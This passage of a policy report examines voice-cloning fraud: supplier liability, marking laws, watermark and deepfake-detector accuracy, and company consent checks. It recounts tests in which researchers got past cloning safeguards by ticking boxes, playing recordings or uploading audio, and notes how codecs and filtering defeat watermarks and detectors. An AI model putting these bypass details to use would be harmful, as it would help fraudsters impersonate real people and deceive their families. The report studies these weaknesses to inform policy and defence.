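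Two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, brought a similar suit against ElevenLabs in 2024, alleging that it had used their recordings to create two of its standard voices. The parties settled, so the court did not rule on whether the company was liable.

In these suits the company allegedly chose the voices, copied them and sold the results, whereas in a cloned-voice fraud a customer supplies the recording and decides what the clone will say. The privacy ruling might help a daughter whose voice a thief had cloned, if she could show that the cloning company itself used her voice for trade by charging for the clone. It does not give her mother a way to recover money she lost to the thief.

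A fraud victim suing a tool maker would have to rely on a claim such as negligence, and would first have to find out which company's software the caller used. If the police never find the caller, there may be no account records linking the cloned voice to a provider.

If the victim identified the provider, it would probably invoke Section 230, so the dispute would be over whether the provider had helped create the content. The provider would argue that the thief supplied the voice and the script, and that its software merely followed his instructions. She would answer that the same lie in an email would not have fooled her, and that she was persuaded by the sound of her daughter, which the provider's software produced.

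Her argument seems stronger. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal, and the false identity is central to a voice-cloning fraud. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect material generated by AI. His remark is not binding, however, and courts have also protected "neutral tools" that users put to illegal purposes. A judge could reasonably decide that a cloning service is such a tool.

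Overcoming a Section 230 defence would only let a fraud victim's case against a voice-cloning company continue. She would still have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, although she was never its customer, and courts are often reluctant to make one person responsible for another's crime. If she accused the company of helping the thief, it could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by failing to remove the group's supporters. The companies knew in general that such people used their services, but they had not consciously taken part in the attack. A cloning company could make the same defence if it knew only that some of its customers were thieves.

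### The Justice Department's guidance

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it would not stop prosecutors from charging a cloning company that joined in a fraud. On 5 November 2026, the day prosecutors unsealed the New York impersonation case, the Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud". According to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), the group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement. It is separate from the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department created in January 2026 in a memo that criticised state-by-state regulation.

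On 3 December Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo, prepared with the task force, on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes, the systems companies use to prevent and detect crimes by their own people. The Department of Justice (2026) addressed the guidance to companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, so it covers developers and tool providers as well as ordinary businesses.

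The DOJ memo sets out six principles. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that AI does not change what prosecutors have to prove. A company is not guilty merely because its system behaved unexpectedly, but it cannot escape liability by using software to commit a crime. Under most laws, poor controls do not by themselves prove criminal intent. Prosecutors should examine what a company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for supervising it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risks. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a company has an effective programme.

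The principle on records could matter most in practice to a voice-cloning company. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the instructions, decisions and warnings surrounding it. The memo mentions zero data retention, in which a model provider doesn't store what customers enter or what the system produces. In voice cloning, that practice would protect an honest customer's recordings, but it would also remove the evidence of who had copied an executive's voice. The memo does not forbid the practice, but prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable and whether the company kept other evidence.

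The principles described above do not require a tool provider to stop its customers from committing fraud. They concern offences for which the company itself may be responsible. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations", and the department says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. A company would be criminally responsible for a customer's theft only if it had taken part with the necessary intent, for instance by knowingly helping. For some offences, wilful blindness is also enough, meaning that the company suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

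A prosecutor's guideline also works differently from a legal duty. If a law required cloning companies to verify consent, a regulator could fine a company that failed to do so, even if no one had yet lost money. The guidance matters only once prosecutors are investigating an offence. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) explains that the quality of a company's compliance programme is one factor in deciding whether to bring charges and what settlement to offer. Victims cannot sue a company for ignoring the guidance, and the department can rewrite it at any time.

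Such guidance can still affect companies that do not intend to break the law, because their lawyers want a good record in case something goes wrong. Prosecutors may give credit for a well-designed programme even when it failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if the company detected the problem early and reported it. But the memo was two days old on 5 December 2026, so it cannot yet have had much effect on how companies build or sell voice tools.

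### A company with fifty abuse reports

These standards give very different results for the same conduct. A hypothetical American company sells voice cloning to 100,000 customers for $10 a month each. A customer uploads a recording, ticks a box to confirm that the speaker agreed, and receives the clone. In one year, the company receives fifty reports of fraud, thirty of which contain enough detail to identify the customer's account. An employee files them all in a folder, and nobody investigates.

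| Standard | Status in early December 2026 | Likely result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's 2022 draft | Dropped | Liable if a customer used a clone to impersonate a business or government official |
| FTC's 2024 supplier clause | Dropped in December 2024 | Probably liable for later frauds from the thirty accounts; the other cases are arguable |
| FTC's impersonation rule | In force | Not liable, because the customers did the impersonating |
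| ELVIS Act | In force in Tennessee | Probably not liable on the narrow reading; at risk on the broad one |
| NO FAKES bill (2025 text) | Not known to have become law | Probably not liable as a toolmaker |
| Negligence suit by a victim | Depends on state law and Section 230 | Uncertain |
| Justice Department guidance | In use by prosecutors | No liability unless the company committed an offence |

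Under the 2024 supplier clause, a company's liability would depend mainly on what it knew and when. Once a credible report had identified a customer's account, the company would find it very hard to explain why it kept providing clones to that customer. Not having read the report would not help, because "reason to know" covers information the company had and ignored.

The twenty reports without account details are harder to judge because they show that some of the company's customers are thieves but not which ones. The FTC might argue that a tick-box does not stop a thief, so the company had reason to know that more frauds would follow. The company would reply that fifty reports among 100,000 customers, or one in 2,000, cannot justify treating every customer as a suspect. The critics' complaint about uncertainty is strongest here, because a company reading the clause could not tell whether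 it had to close thirty accounts or redesign its product.

The reports would matter much less under the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill, because their tool clauses depend on what the product is mainly for. Even 5,000 fraudulent customers would be only 5% of the total. On the narrow reading, a company whose business was mostly honest could therefore ignore every report it received and remain outside these clauses. That is a serious weakness in a law against fraud, though it may be acceptable in one meant to stop people from selling unauthorised copies of singers.

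The reports would help a victim who sued for negligence, because the company could hardly claim that it had not foreseen such frauds. They would help her most if one of them had named the thief who later called her. If all fifty were about other thieves, it would be harder for her to argue that a proper response to the reports would have prevented her loss.

Prosecutors would need considerably more than careless filing, which is not fraud. If a manager read the reports, noticed that the thirty accounts brought in a lot of money, and ordered staff to stop opening complaints, that would begin to look like wilful blindness, and the company's own emails could prove it. The new guidance would then affect how prosecutors treated the company, but the case would depend on ordinary criminal law.

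### The case for supplier liability

The practical argument for acting on suppliers is that they are few and easy to find, while fraudsters are numerous and often abroad. Courts can enforce an order against a business with a website, bank account and paying customers much more easily than against an unknown caller. Khan argued that liability should match "capability and control", and a cloning company has some control that victims and banks lack, because it can refuse to make the clone.

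Voice-cloning companies can take several precautions that look inexpensive. They can ask the person whose voice is being cloned to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, then check that the voice matches the uploaded recording. This would stop a scammer who had only a few clips from social media, at least until he found a way to fake the sentence. Companies can also require customers to prove their identity and close accounts after credible reports of misuse. Some have introduced such checks voluntarily, but they bear the cost and may lose customers to rivals that don't.

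Britain's refund rule makes banks bear the cost of the fraud, but the company whose tool cloned the voice may still keep the thief's subscription fee. Making that company pay part of the loss would give it a reason to spend money on prevention, as the rule already does for banks.

### The case against it

Strict checks could exclude people with some of the best reasons to use voice cloning. Someone who has already lost the ability to speak cannot read a random sentence aloud, and may have only old recordings. A company could make an exception after checking medical evidence, but that requires trained staff and adds another procedure that a thief might exploit. Small companies may be unable to afford this, even if large ones easily can.

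A consent requirement also affects speech. Satirists who imitate a president's voice do not normally ask permission, and the US Constitution gives political satire strong protection. The FTC added language to its final rule to exclude impersonation that is not material to a commercial transaction, partly to avoid this problem. A supplier that fears being sued over any unauthorised clone would probably refuse satirists as well as fraudsters, since it gains little from either and could lose a great deal.

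This objection is much weaker against a duty to respond to reports of fraud. Closing the account of a customer who used a clone to demand bail money does not prevent anyone from mocking a president. Customers would need a way to appeal, since there would be mistakes and malicious reports. But such a duty would have required the imaginary company to act on the thirty accounts, without having to approve every use of a voice in advance.

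Giving some legal protection to suppliers who follow identified good practices would answer the argument that companies would not know what the law expected. An anti-abuse group for email and mobile services suggested this in comments to the FTC about website addresses, but it could also work for voice cloning. A company that verified consent, kept basic account records and investigated credible reports within a few days could be protected if a thief still misused its service. The FTC declined to adopt the idea in 2024, although it addresses most of the complaints that later helped to defeat the supplier clause.

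The hardest objection to answer is that thieves would move to tools beyond the law's reach. When someone uses an open-weight model, no company checks consent or receives complaints. A group as organised as the one described in the New York indictment could presumably install such a model, and liability for commercial services would do little to stop it.

Making tool makers liable might still stop less capable offenders. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice relied on a commercial website. Extra work and a real risk of identification would have deterred some people in his position, though nobody has measured how many.

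That uncertainty is a good reason not to make suppliers pay for every fraud committed with their products, but it doesn't justify letting them ignore a report that names the account involved. A rule limited to such reports would cost suppliers little and barely affect lawful uses, though many thieves might eventually move to other tools. The FTC's 2024 clause would have covered these reports along with many less clear cases, but the agency abandoned the whole clause without trying a narrower one.

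## Duties to mark and detect synthetic media

Marking laws require companies that offer AI generators to mark what the software produces, whoever the customer is. This duty applies before anyone misuses a tool, whereas liability for suppliers would have applied only afterwards. Unlike most anti-fraud measures, marking laws place duties directly on companies that make AI tools. China, South Korea, India, California and the European Union all had such laws in force by December 2026. But a mark seldom helps someone who answers a call from a cloned voice.

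### How an audio watermark works

A watermarking system has a generator, which adds a hidden signal, and a detector, which looks for it and gives each clip a score. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and any clip that scores above it counts as marked. A lower threshold catches more marks that noise or compression has damaged, but it produces more false alarms on unmarked speech.

Some watermarks only indicate that a mark is present. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 22 audio watermarks, explains that others carry a short message, which the generator writes into the sound as a string of bits (0s and 1s) and the detector reads back. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that hides 32 bits in one second of audio. Its detector tries to read the message at every 0.05-second step along the recording.

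With this method, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the detection threshold. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit codes, and a one-minute call has about 1,200 positions to check. If the bits the detector reads from unmarked speech are as random as coin tosses, a detector that accepts only an exact match with an expected code will raise a false alarm on about one unmarked call in 3.6 million. If it tolerates up to four wrong bits, so that it can still recognise a mark after a bad connection, the rate could be as high as one call in 90.

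### Metadata, and detectors that need no mark

Provenance metadata is information attached to a file, such as which system made it and when. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered that information since. Signed metadata is easy to check, but according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, it can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads the file. It doesn't survive a phone call, because the phone network transmits only the sound.

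A third approach, which needs no cooperation from the toolmaker, is to train a classifier on genuine and synthetic speech to tell them apart. This can work on clones from any tool, including one whose maker ignores the law, but the classifier may learn features specific to particular generators instead of those common to synthetic speech. According to *Watermarking across Modalities*, a different vocoder, the component that produces the final sound, can be enough to make the classifier miss a fake. It can also mistake genuine speech for a fake if the recording has been processed with a vocoder used in its training data.

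### Five marking laws

| | Who must mark | What they must mark | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of AI systems, including foreign ones whose output people use in the EU | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
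| California | Producers of public generators with over a million monthly users | Synthetic images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 |
| China | Generation services, with further duties for platforms and users | Synthetic text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Online services that let users make synthetic media | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Loss of legal immunity for users' content | 20 February 2026 |
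| South Korea | Businesses that offer generative AI | Generated output, with a clear notice on deepfakes | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

The European duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies to providers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. That includes a voice-cloning company, whether or not it trained the model. A developer that only supplies a model to other companies does not have the same duty, but the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages such developers to build a watermark into the model.

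In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) lists realistic speech "in a specific person's voice" among the outputs that providers must mark. It exempts assistive tools that speak for people with disabilities without changing their meaning. Providers must also make available a detector that can read the marks. The marks must withstand ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible.

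The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. For audio, it requires signed metadata and a watermark, plus a detector that is free to use, with limited exceptions. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Until then, someone with a suspicious recording may have to try one company's detector after another.

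By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission's list included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai, but not ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its methods are adequate.

The Act also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The Commission treats use as professional if someone regularly makes money from it, so the duty probably applies to career fraudsters. It is useful against careless advertisers but not against fraudsters, who are unlikely to comply.

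The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. National authorities handle most enforcement. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and that the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking. There was no public sign of a fine as of 5 December, three days after the last deadline.

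The same amendment banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. A provider therefore has to prevent the abuse, and the maximum fine rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The EU has no equivalent rule for voice fraud. A company that marks its output properly complies with the marking duty even if it lets customers clone any voice without checking consent.

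California's AI Transparency Act applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a large public generator, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025). It covers developers more directly than Article 50 does, but its threshold of a million monthly users excludes small cloning services. Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in audio, images and video, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The National Law Review reports that a company must revoke a business's licence to its system within 96 hours of learning that the business has stopped adding the disclosures.

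From January 2027, websites that host AI systems for others to download must not knowingly offer generators that omit the disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. This could affect open-weight voice models.

China's labelling measures require synthetic audio to carry an audible label and a hidden one. The audible label is a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, though a notice in the app can replace it. The hidden label is metadata that identifies the service and the item, and the measures also encourage watermarks. A customer can ask for a file without the audible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. A fraudster would choose this option, but the record would be evidence. Platforms must check uploads for metadata and label content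 that appears synthetic.

An earlier set of Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt customers to obtain consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025. The campaign's targets included products that cloned voices or faces without consent, but the total does not show how many did so.

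India's rules require an audible disclosure at the start of synthetic audio and, where technically feasible, metadata with a unique identifier. They also require services to take reasonable technical steps against unlawful fakes, including those that misrepresent a real person's voice in a way likely to deceive, which closely describes a cloned-voice scam. But the main penalty is that the company loses its immunity for what users do, so a victim or prosecutor would still need another law that makes the company liable.

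The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is much smaller than the EU's. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so until early 2027 a company that ignores the duty risks little more than an official request to comply.

### Whether the frauds led to these laws

Work on most of these laws began before the best-known frauds. China's first rules on synthetic media took effect on 10 January 2023, ten days before Jennifer DeStefano received her call. The rules were still partly aimed at fraud. When the Cyberspace Administration announced them in December 2022, it said that criminals were using the technology to impersonate people and commit fraud.

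The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required users of deepfake systems to disclose their fakes, but did not require providers to add machine-readable marks. Negotiators added that duty later and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The frauds of 2023 could have prompted the duty, but the Biden robocall and the theft from Arup could not have, because both happened the month after the agreement. *Recital 133* of the Act, which gives the reasons for the duty, lists "fraud, impersonation and consumer deception" alongside misinformation and manipulation, but doesn't mention any particular case.

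California's bill dates from 17 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*. That was four days before voters received the Biden robocall, and before the public knew about the Arup theft. The legislature classed the bill as consumer protection, but that category is too broad to show that voice fraud prompted it.

India's government cited financial fraud as a reason for its draft rules in October 2025, along with misinformation, reputational damage and election interference. In South Korea, the deepfake scandal that dominated the news in 2024 concerned sexual images. Fraud therefore probably added to the support for marking synthetic media, but most legislators were worried about what people see online and designed the duties accordingly.

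### How well marks and detectors survive a call

Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy by its equal error rate, which is the percentage of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same percentage of genuine clips. A perfect detector scores 0% and guessing scores 50%.

Detectors do well on one standard test that includes phone transmission, but the fakes in it come from generators built by 2019. The test, ASVspoof 2021 LA, contains 181,566 clips, according to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026). Its fakes were made with 13 methods that are absent from the training data, and the clips pass through seven transmission conditions, including several codecs, which compress sound for sending. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) reports an equal error rate of 0.82% for one detector on this test.

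Detectors did much worse on unfamiliar material. In the same benchmark, a strong detector had an error rate of 13.06% on a set of Chinese speech, and a weaker one had 49.11%, close to guessing. The hardest fakes to detect came from recent generators that use a neural codec, a network that compresses speech into a code and then rebuilds the sound from it.

*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) found the same weakness. One detector had an equal error rate of 9.07% on the newer ASVspoof 5 test and 33.09% on speech from codec-based generators. Training it on codec-based speech reduced the error rate on that speech to 10.67% but raised the rate on ASVspoof 5 to 51.63%. A company might avoid this failure by training on both kinds together, but it would still have to keep up with new generators.

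Compression causes further errors. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of deepfake audio found in public. The error rate was 8.28% on the original clips, 25.13% after ordinary codecs had compressed them to the lowest bitrate tested, and 43.31% after one neural codec. Neural codecs are a particular problem because genuine calls may also pass through them, and a detector that learns to treat their traces as signs of a fake may flag a real caller.

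*SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.25% on wideband audio and 5.05% on speech sent through a simulated traditional phone line, which removes everything above 4 kHz. The two tests used different speakers and generators, so the phone line may not explain the whole difference. The results are still a useful indication of how well a detector designed for live calls can perform.

Watermarks also weaken in transmission. *SoK* reproduced nine methods, and none withstood every distortion tested. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that existing watermarks added after generation fail when the audio passes through neural codecs or noise-removal software, and presents a sturdier one trained with such distortions. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) also trained watermarks against neural codecs, and found that the choice of codec strongly affected how well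 the marks survived other codecs. Training with two codecs that compress speech heavily gave promising results against unfamiliar codecs.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a watermark designed to counter phone scams. It survived common distortions and high-fidelity codecs but not strong filtering. The detector's chance of scoring a marked clip above an unmarked one fell to 0.76 when a filter kept only a band of frequencies, and to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when a filter removed the low ones. Watermarks are improving, but a law that requires companies to add them does not ensure that they will still be readable at the other end of a call.

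### A thousand false alarms

Even a good detector would have the same trouble as human listeners in screening ordinary calls, because so few of those calls use cloned voices. If a phone company checked 100,000 calls, 10 of which used a cloned voice, a detector that caught 90% of clones and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls would catch nine of the clones. It would also flag about 1,000 genuine calls, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be right.

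In a laboratory test on the ASVspoof 2021 set, which has almost nine fakes for every genuine clip, only about one in 800 of the same detector's warnings would be wrong. The detector's error rates are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the proportion of fakes.

In the phone company's example, half the warnings would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about one genuine call in 11,000. At SENTRY's telephone error rate, it would flag about 5,000 of them. People who receive that many false warnings soon learn to ignore them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, cites research with older adults on this warning fatigue.

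Detection is far more useful when there is a reason for suspicion. If a bank used the same detector on 1,000 calls of which 100 were clones, it would catch 90 clones and wrongly flag only nine genuine calls. A bank could get such a group of calls by checking only callers who ask to move a large sum to a new account. Watermark detectors can have much lower false-alarm rates because they look for a known signal, but they miss every clone from a tool that does not add a watermark.

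### The Voice Cloning Challenge

On 16 November 2023, the day the FCC published its inquiry into AI robocalls, the FTC announced a competition for ways to protect people from voice cloning. The competition offered a top prize of $25,000 and sought ideas that would shift responsibility from consumers to companies. The FTC said that if no workable ideas emerged, policymakers should treat this as an early warning and consider stricter limits on the technology.

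In April 2024 the agency named four winners. OmniSpeech's AI Detect uses AI to distinguish real from synthetic speech. Pindrop, which received a separate award for larger organisations, detects clones in real time. DeFake, from Washington University in St. Louis, adds small distortions to a recording before its owner posts it, which makes the voice harder to clone. OriginStory, led by researchers at Arizona State University, is a microphone with sensors that confirm a living person is speaking.

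None of the four was a complete solution. The two detectors can raise false alarms, DeFake can't protect recordings that are already online, and OriginStory requires people to buy new microphones. Pindrop was already an established supplier of voice security to call centres, where detection has the best chance of working. No public evidence shows that any of the four has become standard in ordinary phone service, and the competition did not require any company to adopt them.

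Researchers have continued to develop OriginStory's approach of authenticating real speech instead of looking for fakes. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system that adds a watermark to a genuine caller's voice during the call. The two phones share a secret key, and one checks that the other has it. In tests, the system authenticated 99.2% of callers on clean speech and over 95% under common distortions, and it accepted no impostors.

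A family could use such a system without any cooperation from toolmakers, but every member would have to set it up beforehand. It would also fail when a family member called from a borrowed phone. The voice Sharon Brightwell heard said the authorities had taken her daughter's phone, which would have explained a missing mark.

### What a mark can still do

A watermark could have warned Brightwell only if the callers had used a tool that added one, the mark had survived the call, and her phone had checked for it automatically. *Can You Tell It's AI?* notes that watermarks generally assume such system-wide deployment. The European rules do not require this deployment on phones. They define "first exposure" as the moment when a person decides to check content, and a mother who believes she is talking to her daughter has no reason to check. An automatic check that found no mark might even reassure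 her, although the clone could have come from a tool that doesn't add one.

Marks could be more useful against the fake celebrity videos in investment advertisements, where the losses are much larger. A platform receives a file instead of a phone call and can examine it before anyone sees it, so metadata is more likely to survive and there is time to run several detectors. The European Commission expects very large platforms to use marks in this way to manage risks, but it only encourages platforms to preserve them. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data and show users what they find. Fraudsters could respond by using unmarked tools, and an advertisement labelled "AI-generated" could still be a scam.

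A mark can also help investigators after a victim has lost money. California's hidden disclosure must include, where feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, and the time it made the content. If the victim saved a voicemail, police could learn from the mark which company to ask for account records, and the victim could learn which company to sue. Prosecutors could also use the mark to prove that a computer produced the voice, as the new deepfake offences require.

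Detectors can sometimes identify the tool that generated a recording even without a watermark. Within days of the Biden robocall, Pindrop concluded that the audio had probably come from ElevenLabs. A watermark carrying the provider's code would be better evidence, because this kind of analysis gives only a probability based on the sound.

Neither method identifies the customer. The European Commission's guidelines say that marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator in order to mark it. This protects the anonymity of satirists and whistleblowers, but also of thieves. Investigators would still need the provider's own records, which would lead to the offender only if the company had kept them and the customer had not signed up with a false name and a stolen card.

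## What voice-cloning companies and model developers changed

American law does not generally require voice-cloning companies to confirm that a speaker has agreed to be cloned or to identify their customers. Several companies have added such checks anyway since 2023, and two large developers have held models back. They usually acted because someone had misused a product or because they expected misuse.

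### ElevenLabs since 2023

ElevenLabs opened its cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were sharing clips of cloned celebrity voices reading hateful material. Trolls also used synthetic voices to harass voice actors and publish their addresses. The trolls said they had used ElevenLabs' software, but the company said its software had produced only one of those clips, which contained no addresses.

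ElevenLabs limited voice cloning to paying customers because, it said, free, anonymous accounts had produced nearly all the malicious material. In June 2023 it released a classifier that estimates whether its software made a clip. Early in 2024 it introduced "no-go voices", a list of public figures whose voices customers may not clone.

Bad publicity is the most likely cause of the 2023 restriction, since it followed the news stories almost immediately and no law required it. The young company also had a financial reason to charge for a popular feature. A year later, a magician cloned President Biden's voice despite the charge.

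The block list worked only for politicians from some countries. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024) reported that six cloning tools produced convincing clones of politicians' voices in 80% of tests. ElevenLabs refused to clone the American and British politicians but accepted Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, according to Michigan Public (2024). Britain and the United States held national elections that year, but the European Union also held elections, so the company seems to have started with the countries where a scandal would hurt it most.

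ElevenLabs' current rules prohibit fraud and the cloning of children's voices. In April 2026 the company told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses both software and staff to look for violations (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). It has also partnered with Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

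### What each safeguard can stop

A hosted service runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse a request before producing any audio.

The most useful check for families is spoken consent, in which the speaker reads a set statement aloud. The service has to confirm that the words match the statement, or any old recording of the speaker will pass, and that the voice matches the sample, or anybody could read the statement. A thief might still use a less careful service to fake the statement, so one lax company weakens the checks at all the others.

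Consent checks also do not prevent fraud that uses ready-made voices. ElevenLabs advertises "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised in connection with romance scams in its letters to voice companies. Romance scammers do not need to copy a particular person's voice, and neither does a fraudster posing as a lawyer the victim has never met.

A block list compares each uploaded voice with stored recordings of prominent people and rejects close matches. It could stop another clone of Biden's voice, or some of the cloned celebrity voices used to promote investments. But it could not have blocked a clone of Sharon Brightwell's daughter's voice, because the company would have had no recording of her to compare.

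Listing everybody would not work either. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking one stranger's voice for another's. It would wrongly reject about one honest customer in 1,000 if the list had 1,000 people on it, and about 63% of honest customers if the list had a million.

Payment and identity checks make it harder to use voice-cloning tools anonymously, and they leave records for the police. But criminals can pay with a stolen card, and a $5 fee is small compared with the $15,000 that Brightwell lost. Identity checks are harder to get around, although the US Treasury has warned banks that criminals use AI to forge identity documents too.

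A company can also scan scripts for language common in scams. This might catch a scammer who pastes the same text hundreds of times, but it will also flag screenwriters and people who make fraud-awareness videos, because a plea for bail money is an ordinary line in their scripts. Voice conversion users supply speech instead of a script, so the service would have to transcribe it first.

Watermarks, classifiers and account records help only after a fraud has occurred, and they deter fraudsters only if they expect the police to request the company's records.

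### The Consumer Reports test

The best independent evidence on consent checks comes from *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American non-profit Consumer Reports published in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, they also sent the companies questions and read their privacy policies.

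| Product | Proof of consent | Price of a clone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box | $5 | No technical barrier |
| Speechify | Tick-box | Free | No technical barrier |
| PlayHT | Tick-box | Free | No technical barrier |
| Lovo | Tick-box | Free | No technical barrier |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | $1 | Researchers got past it by playing a recording from a computer |
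| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Free | Harder to defeat, but vulnerable to a clone from another service |

The prices and the results for the last two products come from NBC Miami, which carried an NBC News report on the test. NBC counted five products with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports said four had failed to take basic steps. The fifth is Resemble AI, which had a technical check, though a weak one. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) was more critical of Descript than NBC was, reporting that its check was also easy to get around.

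Opening an account was just as easy. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. One of these four had the best consent check, even though its identity check was among the weakest.

Some companies did not answer Consumer Reports' questions. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards to prevent the creation of deepfakes". That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's check, which someone could defeat by playing audio through a computer's loudspeaker.

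The test covered only the first barrier, the consent check. The colleague presumably agreed to take part, so whoever ticked the box was probably telling the truth, and the companies had no later fraud to notice. A service that let the clone through might still close the account once somebody used the clone to demand money, but that would be too late for the first victim. The test does show that four companies could not tell a person with permission from one without it.

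Consumer Reports recommended that voice-cloning companies collect spoken consent statements and credit card details, watermark their audio and scan for harmful scripts. It also suggested that they consider making clones under staff supervision instead of letting customers make their own. It argued that products with minimal safeguards might already violate consumer protection law. It later sent the FTC a petition with more than 75,000 signatures and, in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, asked the agency to investigate such companies and resume work on its rule against impersonating individuals. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a voice-cloning company since.

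### Speechify sixteen months later

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, one of the six companies tested earlier. UCLA law students had tested the product themselves and prepared the complaint.

Speechify had begun showing users a script to read aloud when they recorded a voice. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), the software did not check whether they had read it, and users could skip it by uploading an audio file. They then ticked a box declaring they had the right to use the voice. The testers found no block on public figures. They cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall from two and a half years earlier.

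They also tried scripts based on well-known scams, and the software read them all. Speechify had put cloning, which NBC listed as free in 2025, in a plan advertised at $19 a month. The Federation says Speechify charges for the whole year at once, which would come to $228. That is a larger obstacle than ElevenLabs' $5, though the Federation also alleges that users can get around some of Speechify's paywalls.

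These allegations come from an advocacy group, and no court has tested them. But anyone with an account can repeat the main experiments, and the results agree with those of Consumer Reports. If the company added the script prompt in response to the earlier criticism, it added something that looks like a check but lacks the comparison needed to make it work. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, described Speechify as still "an easy vector for abuse".

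### Letters from senators

On 16 April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed. She cited the Consumer Reports test, an earlier examination of eight cloning services by the news outlet Proof, and grandparent scams in her state. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) describes the letters as part of her wider investigation of scams.

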